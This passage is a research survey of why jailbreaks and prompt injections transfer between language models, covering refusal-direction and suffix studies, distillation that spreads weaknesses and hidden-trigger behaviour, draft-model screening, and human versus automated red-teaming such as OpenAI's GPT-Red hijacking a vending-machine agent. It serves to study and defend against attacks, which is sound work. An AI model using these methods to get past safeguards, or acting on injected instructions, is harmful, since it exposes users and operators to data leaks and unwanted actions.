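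Some of the developers had a stake in the results. Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper. This probably did not affect the ranking much, because the models had anonymous names and agents' actions were checked automatically.

### Later tests and competitions

Gray Swan has since tested newer models with some of the 2025 attacks, choosing indirect ones that had worked on several models. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 gives their success rate as 0.1% for one attempt and 4.8% within 100 attempts, across 19 scenarios. In 2025, a single attack from the full benchmark broke the models' rules for 20–60% of the target behaviours, and ten attacks did so for nearly all of them on most models.

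Anthropic says its models have nearly saturated this benchmark, and it warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, running without extra safeguards, failed in 71 of 129 environments in a newer test that used professional red-teamers' attacks on agents that browse the web. When an attack no longer transfers to a new model, replaying it can't show whether the model is more robust in general or developers have trained it against similar attacks.

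Anthropic has replaced the 2025 benchmark in its tests with a newer one. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 broadly effective attacks. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

Gray Swan opened its largest competition so far on 20 October 2026, again on indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the competition had new scenarios each week until 2 November and $300,000 in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed no results at the start of December.

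The results may be hard to compare with earlier ones. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the models on the public site have guardrails, which may include the kind of filter that developers switched off for the previous competition. The attackers have changed too. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking agents now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A lower success rate in the new round could therefore reflect better models, added filters or fewer skilled attackers.

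## Why attacks transfer: studies of models' internal representations

Both competitions found that attacks carry over between developers' models, but neither could show whether those attacks exploit something the models have in common. Researchers have offered two main explanations. The first is that developers teach refusal in similar ways, so their models may fail on the same unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The second is that if two models represent text in similar ways, a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model's representations may also work on the other. Both explanations can be true, and they are hard to separate because models with similar training often have similar representations.

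### Gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that a model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse. This may be why attacks written in verse worked.

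Wei and colleagues' argument implies that an attack will work on two developers' models if both developers have left the same gap, though explaining transfer was not their main aim. Their tests of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 allow a rough check of this. The researchers used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, collected one reply per request and labelled the replies by hand.

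| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| The persona that did best on GPT-4 | 75% | 0% |
| Request in a standard text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| The combination of techniques that did best on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The persona failed completely on Claude, which refused even a harmless request presented in the same way. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play, which is apparently why the attack did not transfer. The encoding, which probably appeared in neither company's safety training, worked about equally often on both models.

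A model's abilities also limit transfer. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not interpret the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies neither refused nor answered them.

Small changes to the attacks gave some evidence for competing objectives. One attack restricted how the model could word its reply and succeeded on 25% of the requests to GPT-4. When Wei and colleagues reversed those restrictions, it succeeded on none. But they could see only the closed models' replies, not the models' training data or internals, and they describe their confirmation of both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses mismatched generalisation to explain why attacks that a model resists individually may succeed when combined.

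### Models that represent text alike

The case for shared representations comes mainly from *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), the final version of the study that replayed 33 types of attack on 20 open-weight models. As a model reads a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called representations or activations, which later layers use to compute the reply.

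Angell and colleagues had a judge model score each of a model's ten replies to an attack from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). They define an attack's strength on the source model as an average:

strength = sum of the ten scores ÷ 10

The attack succeeds on the target model if its best score is at least 0.5. This standard is lenient, because an attack that fails nine times out of ten still counts as a success.

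To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each instruction's representation about 80% of the way through the model's layers. They then linked every instruction to the 100 others whose representations were nearest to it. The similarity score compares the two sets of links:

similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in either model

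Suppose two models have 1,000 links each and share 600 of them. Together they have 1,000 + 1,000 − 600 = 1,400 distinct links, so the score is 600 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.43. Because the instructions are harmless, the score doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

The last measure, the AUROC, shows how well an attack's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. For example, if two successful attacks had source strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 and two failed ones had 0.6 and 0.1, the successful attack was stronger in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

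No pair of models with high similarity had a low AUROC, though some pairs with low similarity had a high one. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC followed similarity much more closely. However, only six models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama. Models from one family share much of their training and also have similar representations, so the pattern can't show which of the two matters.

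A high AUROC also doesn't mean that attacks transfer often. It could be close to 1 even if only a handful of attacks can break the target, provided those were the strongest attacks on the source.

Angell and colleagues found that persona attacks transferred far more often than attacks that hide the request in a cipher. They infer that natural language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. But a cipher also fails when the target can't decode it, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 14 of the 20 models have nine billion parameters or fewer. The 2023 results for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 also showed the opposite pattern, since the encoding attack worked on both models and the persona attack on only one. Transfer may depend as much on what the target can decode and what its developer has trained it to refuse as on shared representations.

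### Training one model on another's harmless answers

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar through distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless, and on 5,120 of its own refusals, which preserved its ability to refuse.

The researchers did this with three pairs of models from different developers: Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B. Similarity rose most in the last pair, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the share of each model's links also found in the other rose from about 44% to 59%. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

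Attacks that were strong on the student were then more successful on the teacher in all three pairs. The first version of the paper plots these increases but doesn't state their size in the text.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because among existing models some third factor, such as shared training data, could produce both similarity and transfer. Here the researchers changed only the student, so the training must have caused the gain.

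For the fixed set of attacks, the gain means that the student became a better predictor of which attacks would work on the teacher. The attacks were no more effective than before, since neither their texts nor the teacher had changed. Angell and colleagues also computed new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. Those computed after distillation worked better on the teachers, so in this test the attacks had improved.

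The experiment gives weaker evidence about why this happened. Distillation can change a student's style of answering and its resistance to attack as well as its representations. If the student became harder to break, only the stronger attacks would still count as strong on it, and those would transfer better to any target. Training the student on a third model's answers would test this. If similar representations explain the transfer, attacks from that student should transfer no better to the original teacher.

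The timing doesn't fully match the proposed explanation either. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

### Whether the internals have to match

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation, that text attacks transfer because models trained on similar data respond to similar inputs in similar ways, even if their internals differ.

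They prove the point for a very simple model. It turns a text x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output with a list of weights w:

output = w · φ(x)

A second model has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The changes to the representation and the weights cancel out, so the two models give the same output for every text, and any text attack that works on one also works on the other.

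An attacker with access to the internals could instead add a vector δ directly to the representation. This changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and the representation has 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the best attack on the first model has an effect on the second that is, on average, only about 1% as large. That effect is also as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the one the attacker wants.

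Gupta and colleagues attacked eight language models by feeding them optimised numbers in place of words. These attacks worked on the models they were optimised for but had little effect on others. Text suffixes could transfer, though unevenly. On models that also read images, the same suffix could succeed on every request with one target model and on none with another.

This account and the one based on representations conflict less than they may seem to. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the two models in that example would have the maximum similarity score of 1 on Angell and colleagues' measure. But if Q also stretches the representations, their nearest neighbours can change, and the score can fall while text attacks still transfer perfectly. So attacks can in principle transfer between models with quite different representations, which is consistent with the pairs for which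 Angell and colleagues found low similarity but a high AUROC.

A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that image attacks seldom transfer because each model maps images into its own internal space. These differences don't always prevent transfer, since the image that Cui and colleagues computed on one small model often worked on other open-weight models when combined with reworded requests.

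### What a successful suffix does inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied the gibberish suffixes of 2023 from the inside. They build on work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's representations:

refusal direction = average representation of harmful prompts − average representation of harmless prompts

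Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues measured three properties:

- Refusal connectivity is how far a request's representation points in the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that amount.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the representation in other directions.

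In a simplified model, each representation has two numbers, and the first measures refusal. If a suffix moves a request from (8, 1) to (3, 5), the refusal connectivity is 8, the push is 5 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

The researchers computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They tried each suffix on the 99 requests they had not computed it for, giving 990,000 combinations per model.

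Suffix push was the most consistent predictor of success. With the other properties at their averages, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Requests with higher refusal connectivity were harder to break on three of the four models. The role of orthogonal shift is less clear, because in the joint analysis a larger shift was associated with more success on two models and less on the other two.

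A suffix computed for one request was slightly more likely to work on another with a similar meaning, but similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model.

Most of these results concern how well a suffix works for other requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than Qwen's did on Llama, the same asymmetry between robust and weak models as in the competitions. Suffixes with more push were again more successful from Llama to Qwen, but too few worked from Qwen to Llama to establish any effect.

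Push describes how a suffix defeats refusal within one model, but not why a suffix computed on Llama would also push Qwen's representations away from refusal. The explanation would have to involve shared representations or similar training.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether rewarding push during the search for suffixes would improve attacks. When they did this on Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate on that model rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.4% at the highest settings. Push therefore seems to have some causal effect, but rewarding it made only a small practical difference.

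### Identical training, different weaknesses

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with the same training data and safety training are vulnerable to the same attacks. They started with 75 models of a billion parameters each, three trained separately on each of 25 pre-training datasets. They then put each model through the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

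Each of the resulting models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers compared how often any two models failed to refuse each prompt. For the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, the third column shows their success rate on the other model as a share of their success rate on the first.

| What the two models share | Correlation between prompts' success rates | Strongest prompts' success on the second model | Pairs with the same best attack template |
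|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run, data and safety training | 0.984 | 99% | 67% |
| Data and safety training | 0.811 | 93% | 27% |
| Safety training only | 0.779 | 92% | not reported |

A new pre-training run changed the models' weaknesses far more than new data did. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated a run with the same random seed on their own hardware, the new model's weaknesses were hardly more similar to the original's than those of a model trained with a different seed. The data mattered more for how often attacks succeeded, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

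These results make it harder to explain transfer by gaps in safety data alone, because models trained on identical data still had different weaknesses. Those weaknesses seem to depend partly on how each model happens to generalise from its training. However, the strongest prompts lost less than a tenth of their success on another model, which supports the simplest reading of the competition results, that some attacks are strong enough to work on many models.

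All 150 models had the same architecture and were tiny by current standards. Models from different developers differ from each other in many more ways than these did. An attack also counted as successful if the model gave any coherent reply that wasn't a refusal, whether or not the reply gave harmful help. Computing Angell and colleagues' similarity score for these 150 models would show whether models that represent text more alike also share more weaknesses when their training data is the same.

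### Closed models and copied outputs

None of these studies measured the internals of a leading closed model. The models that Angell and colleagues studied all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The same mechanisms plausibly operate in larger models, but the replay experiments don't confirm it. For example, the scripted conversations from gpt-oss-120b worked far more often on Gemini 3 Flash than on Claude Opus 4.7. Claude may represent the scripts differently, or Anthropic may have trained it better to refuse them, but outsiders can't tell which.

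The distillation experiment also raises the possibility that developers who train on one another's outputs make their models vulnerable to the same attacks. Zou and colleagues had already suggested this in 2023 for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

Other distillation studies partly support this idea. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), researchers deliberately weakened the safety of teacher models, and the weakness could pass to student models through harmless training data. The paper warns especially about students that share the teacher's base architecture.

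But a model trained on another model's outputs does not pick up all of its behaviour. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teacher models that refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' written outputs picked up little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' full word probabilities could pick up much more. Customers of a closed model usually see mainly the written outputs, so broad traits, such as a general readiness to comply, may spread between developers more easily than a weakness to one particular wording.

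A student model can also become less safe without inheriting anything from its teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that models became easier to jailbreak after training on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though only 3.1% of attacks on o1-mini succeeded. The paper suggests that distillation amplified the teacher's small weaknesses, and that the students may also have lost some of their own safety training, which would have made them less safe whoever the teacher was.

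There is experimental evidence that distillation can make attacks transfer better between small open-weight models. The idea that it explains transfer between today's commercial models is still conjecture, and testing it would require knowing which models were trained on which other models' outputs.

### Using transfer to screen prompts

Transfer can also help defenders. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026), a very small model answers each prompt before the large model receives it. If an attack written for the large model also works on the small one, the small model's answers will reveal the attack.

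The draft model writes 20 answers, and a safety classifier, LlamaGuard 2, checks each one together with the prompt. If the classifier flags more than 15% of them (at least four), the system blocks the prompt. The drafts can be poor because no user reads them. An attack doesn't have to work every time to trigger the block.

Cai and colleagues tested this on three target models, including Llama 3 70B, with two kinds of automated attack, GCG (the search that produced the 2023 suffixes) and AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts). The best version of the classifier lowered the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.74% for AutoDAN. It is unclear whether these figures are relative reductions or percentage points.

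The difference is probably due to how well the attacks transferred. GCG attacks written for the large models worked on some draft models up to 88% of the time. The highest rate for AutoDAN was 53%, and most were below 20%. Newer small models were less useful as draft models because fewer attacks worked on them.

Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, compared with up to 334 seconds when the classifier waited for the large model's full reply. Screening missed 17.38% fewer attacks on average than that slower check, but the results varied so widely that it was consistently better only for Llama 3.

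The system let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the classifier alone. An appendix gives 95% at a more lenient threshold, which should have let through more of them. The prompts were ordinary questions and writing tasks, so the results don't show how often the system would block a legitimate question about a sensitive subject.

Some of these results count as transfer only in a loose sense. One of the two draft models in the final system, OPT-125M, dates from 2022 and never had safety training, so an attack had no refusals to overcome. The model may have produced harmful text just because the prompt asked for it. That result is still useful for screening, but it is little evidence that safety-trained models share weaknesses.

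The design also has a weakness that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, when they argued that a safeguard needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A draft model that can't read an encoded request will write harmless nonsense, and the prompt may pass. Cai and colleagues did not test encoded requests, or attackers who know about the screen and look for prompts that work only on the large model. They argue that such prompts would be hard to compute because the two models divide text into different units. That argument applies to searches that calculate changes from both models' parameters, but an attacker model can revise its prompts in plain language without those calculations.

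## Human and automated attackers compared on the same targets

Panfilov and colleagues could only forecast how human attackers would do against better models, but other researchers have tested people and automated attackers on the same targets. People did far better in 2024, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported that its trained attacker model, GPT-Red, outperformed them. These results are hard to compare because in nearly every study one side had more time, attempts or access to the target.

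### The first comparisons

The earliest studies compared automated attacks with prompts that people had already written, rather than with people writing new ones. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced an automated attack called PAIR and compared it with the ten most successful jailbreak templates from a public website. Chao and colleagues call this "not necessarily a fair comparison", since using only the most successful templates favoured the human side.

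*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Its human baseline was also a fixed set of templates from the internet, with each harmful request inserted into them. On average, the templates succeeded 27.3% of the time, PAIR 40.7%, and plain requests roughly 25%. These results are weak evidence of human ability because nobody adapted the templates to the request or the model. The human figure is also an average over all the templates, whereas PAIR submits only the prompt its search selected.

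Some models had apparently learned to resist the jailbreak templates. The templates succeeded 24.5% of the time on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2.8% on the November version, even though the success rate of requests without a template rose from 21% to 33%. OpenAI had probably trained the newer version to refuse well-known templates.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, recruited experienced human red-teamers to attack versions of Llama 3 with four different defences. Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading models before release. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, one person had 30 minutes to converse with the model. A second or third person could start over if the first got only a partial answer or a reviewer rejected the result. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, including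 PAIR and GCG, each limited to one turn of conversation.

| Defence | People | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, so only the other three rows compare human and automated attacks within one study. In all three, human attackers succeeded on more requests than the six automated attacks combined.

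But the human attackers could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successful attacks took more than one turn. The gap may therefore reflect the advantage of a conversation over a single message as much as that of a person over a program. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the automated method most similar to the human attacks, because its code was not yet available. Two of the automated attacks also had an advantage over the human attackers, because they could use the model's parameters. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells human red-teaming.

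The study shows that a defence can stop automated attacks and still fail against people. CYGNET had the best record against automated attacks, but people broke it more often than they broke RR.

A year later, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack RR, also known as Circuit Breakers. This stronger attacker reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests. It could read a description of the defence, and its training used the target's word probabilities, which Li and colleagues' red-teamers could not see. Even so, weak attackers evidently explain much of why automated success rates were low in 2024.

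### Hundreds of people and one automated search

Nasr and colleagues also compared people with an automated search using indirect prompt injection. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They planted text in simulated workplaces and travel services, watched the target agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their attacks. In the automated search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks. It received the target's responses and a score from a critic model, and could query the target up to 800 times.

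People and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and sometimes a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

This compares a single run of the search with a crowd. Usually fewer than 500 people attempted each scenario, but even 200 people would have a large advantage. If each had only a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97^200, or more than 99%. More runs would also have helped the search. If each run had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, at least one of two runs would succeed in 90% of scenarios, and at least one of four in 99%. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect restarting to help. Extra queries within a run would probably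 help less, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

Nasr and colleagues also report that people needed fewer queries and that the best participant used as few as 50. That figure appears to be per participant, so 200 people with 50 queries each could have sent 10,000 in total.

The comparison with individuals is more even. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. These three were unusually committed and put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. Their results suggest that in 2025 one automated run was about as good as a determined individual, but three people are too few to show which was better.

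The competition's success rates per submission are much less useful for comparison. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, so people kept submitting after they had succeeded. In one scenario, 28.8% of submissions worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 43.7% worked with one. The defence is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack. Participants may have reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version, or different people may have attempted the two versions.

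### People with and without scripts

Automation can also mean a simple program that sends many variations of a prompt. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where the company Dreadnode hosts security challenges. In a typical challenge, the user tries to get a model to reveal protected information. Users could type into a chat window or send queries from their own code.

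Users who automated any of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. These rates count all of a user's work on one challenge as a single attempt. About 2% of individual queries succeeded.

Users automated at least part of the work in 347 of these efforts, about 5% of the total. They solved 76.9% of the 160 that were fully automated and 63.1% of the 187 that combined automation with manual work.

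Users chose their own methods, so the difference may come from the users. Someone who can write a program to attack a model may also know more about models and be more persistent. Mulla and colleagues had no record of who used a script, so they inferred it from patterns in the queries, using fixed rules, a trained classifier and two language models. The rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 queries as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. This adds to the problem, because a user who gave up after three tries counted as a failure of manual work.

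Some bias may be in the opposite direction. If people turned to scripts after failing by hand, the mixed efforts would include more of the hard cases. Mulla and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

People who solved a challenge by hand were often faster, and about five times faster on some creative challenges. That fits a division of labour in which a person comes up with an idea and a script tries many versions of it. The study supports using scripts to try the versions, but it doesn't show that a program could have come up with the ideas, because people produced both sets of results.

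### Attackers that start from human work

In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), Kritz and colleagues had human red-teamers jailbreak a model so that it would agree to attack other models, which it then did automatically. Scale AI, where the research took place, reports success rates against GPT-4o of 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 98% for human red-teamers. Panfilov and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the most capable attacker models perform on par with experienced people.

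GPT-4o was too easy a target to show whether the attacker models equal human experts. Both succeeded on nearly every request, so a large difference in skill may have produced only a small difference in scores. On strongly defended models, according to Scale AI, the attacker models still did worse than algorithms that use a model's internals. They also needed an expert's jailbreak to start. The result is better evidence that Anthropic's and Google's models can jailbreak an OpenAI model than that they do it as well as human experts.

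Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, compared attack methods designed by people with methods proposed by a machine. Their system chooses and combines methods from a library for each request. One part of it reads recent research papers, proposes new attacks and writes the code for them. On 240 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 70B, the system succeeded 75% of the time with only the human-designed methods, 78% with only the machine-proposed ones and 82% with both, although the paper's text gives 86% for the combination.

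The three-point difference between the first two is about seven requests, which could easily be chance. The labels are also misleading. One of the four "human" methods is PAIR, in which a language model writes every prompt. The eight machine-proposed methods include several that researchers had already published, along with some new ones based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references. The experiment shows that a language model can turn published research into working attacks, but not that it invents better attacks than people do.

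The study also compared human and automated attacks more directly. An expert known as Pliny had written a fixed jailbreak prompt, which was not tailored to individual requests. It succeeded on 14% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while PAIR, an automated search that used about 25 queries per request, succeeded on 4%. PAIR did better on GPT-4o, by 53% to 37%, and the two were nearly equal on Llama 3.1 70B.

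Zhou, Wu and colleagues also had their system write test cases from short descriptions of risks, such as "hate speech", and compared them with a benchmark compiled by people. The system's test cases succeeded 90% of the time on Llama 3 8B, and the benchmark's succeeded 21% of the time. However, the system revised its test cases when they failed, while the benchmark was fixed, so the gap is clearer evidence of the value of adapting to the target than of any difference between human and machine writing.

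### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red learned to attack through self-play, in which attacking and defending models train against each other. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5 as the attacker and put it through many rounds of the following kind:

1. The training system gives a defending model an ordinary task, such as reading emails or editing code, and chooses a place where outside text enters the task.
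2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data. It tries out drafts on the defender and then submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real attacker could not control.
4. The system rewards GPT-Red if the attack works, and rewards the defender if it resists and completes its original task. Both models then update.

As the defenders improve, simple attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find better ones. Training against a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow range of methods, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders at once. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

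Testing its drafts helped the attacker even without this training. In an earlier experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

### GPT-Red and the competition's human attackers

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition on hidden instructions. They removed the human-written attacks, had models write new ones, and tested these on GPT-5.1.

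| Attacker | Could test drafts on GPT-5.1 | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | About the same as people |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Much higher than without testing |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Highest, well above people |

The same model wrote the attacks in both GPT-5.5 results, so the difference between them shows that access to the target accounts for a substantial part of the automated attackers' success. Training also contributes, since GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of queries.

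GPT-Red's lead over people is harder to interpret because it depends on what the human average includes. If the average covers every attempt in the competition, it counts people's failed drafts, while GPT-Red's result excludes its own. If the average comes from replaying finished attacks, some may have been written for other models by people who had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.1. In either case, a small group of participants produced most of the successful attacks, so beating the average attack is much easier than beating the best attackers.

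GPT-Red also had the advantage of having trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, whereas the human participants could not see the names of the models they attacked. But the competition's tasks differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it did not succeed just by memorising attacks for particular scenarios.

Wallace and colleagues say the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. This limit matters because people had designed the test's scenarios, chosen the attacker's goals and decided where the attack would go. GPT-Red only had to write a successful text within those constraints, which is a different skill from finding a new way into a product.

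GPT-Red can attack systems it was not trained on. In OpenAI's office, an AI agent from Andon Labs runs a vending machine, talking to customers and setting prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The test had no human attackers for comparison.

### Attacks that work on one defender and fail on another

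A strong attacker does not necessarily write attacks that transfer. In an early version of the training, Wallace and colleagues used nine defenders and tried the attacks found on each one against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses particular to each defender. This is a sensible way to beat one target, but an attacker who cannot query the target would need less specialised attacks.

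In another test, attacks from GPT-Red's training were replayed on other GPT models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on the later ones. That fits the pattern in the competitions, where attacks that beat robust models often worked on weaker ones too.

Neither result shows how well GPT-Red's attacks transfer between developers. Wallace and colleagues name only OpenAI models as targets, and they do not identify the model behind the vending machine. Testing GPT-Red on Claude or Gemini, first with access to the target and then by replay, would show how much of its ability depends on having trained against OpenAI's models.

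### Old human attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, none worked. The automatic check recorded one success, but a person found that result was wrong.

The participants wrote their attacks for older models, so this does not show that people can no longer break GPT-5.6. Someone attacking GPT-5.6 directly could read its replies, discard what failed and try something else. That can make a large difference. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a standard fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but their automated search succeeded in 75% of the same kind of tasks.

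New attacks on GPT-5.6 still sometimes worked. GPT-Red succeeded just under 4% of the time in the competition's scenarios. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on sets of attacks and tasks kept out of its training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of them, depending on the set. Because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, an attacker with a different style might do better than GPT-Red.

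The replay shows that copying these old attacks is no longer enough, which is an improvement for users. Testing whether people can still write successful new attacks would require a new competition with GPT-5.6 as a target.

### Which comparisons are fair

The studies differ in how much effort each side made, what it could learn about the target and who came up with the strategies.

| Comparison | Human side | Automated side | Access to the target | Who devised the strategies |
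|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Fixed templates from the internet | Mostly a search for each request | Automated side only | People wrote the templates and designed the searches |
| Li and colleagues | Up to three experts, 30 minutes each | Six single-turn attacks | People could converse; two automated attacks used parameters | Experts; published methods |
| Nasr and colleagues, pooled | Hundreds of people, any success counts | One run of up to 800 queries | Both sides | Participants; Gemini 2.5 Pro, using familiar ideas |
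| Nasr and colleagues, individuals | Three people, unequal effort | The same single run | Both sides | As above |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users working by hand | Users who chose to automate | Both sides | Mainly people on both sides |
| *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* | Expert red-teamers | Attacker models that experts had first jailbroken | Attacker models saw replies | Experts; attacker models with an expert's help |
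| AutoRedTeamer | Four "human" methods, including PAIR | Eight machine-proposed methods | The same system ran both | Largely human researchers on both sides |
| GPT-Red | Competition participants | One trained attacker | Both sides, but GPT-Red had trained on related models | Participants; GPT-Red |

Nasr and colleagues' comparison with individuals is the fairest test of people against a machine, and it suggests that the two were about equally good at prompt injection in 2025. Their comparison of the crowd's pooled results with a single automated run is unfair as a test of skill but useful to a developer deciding how to test a product. The crowd succeeded in nine scenarios where the automated run had failed, so passing one automated test is weak evidence that a product will withstand attacks from a large public.

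GPT-Red's result is good evidence that a trained automated attacker with access to the target can beat the average human attack in a competition. It is weaker evidence about the best human attackers, and it does not test Panfilov and colleagues' forecast. Testing that would require trying people of similar skill on a series of increasingly capable models. In the other comparisons, including the one between human-written poems (62% success) and machine-written poems (43%), the two sides differed in too many other ways to show which attacks better.

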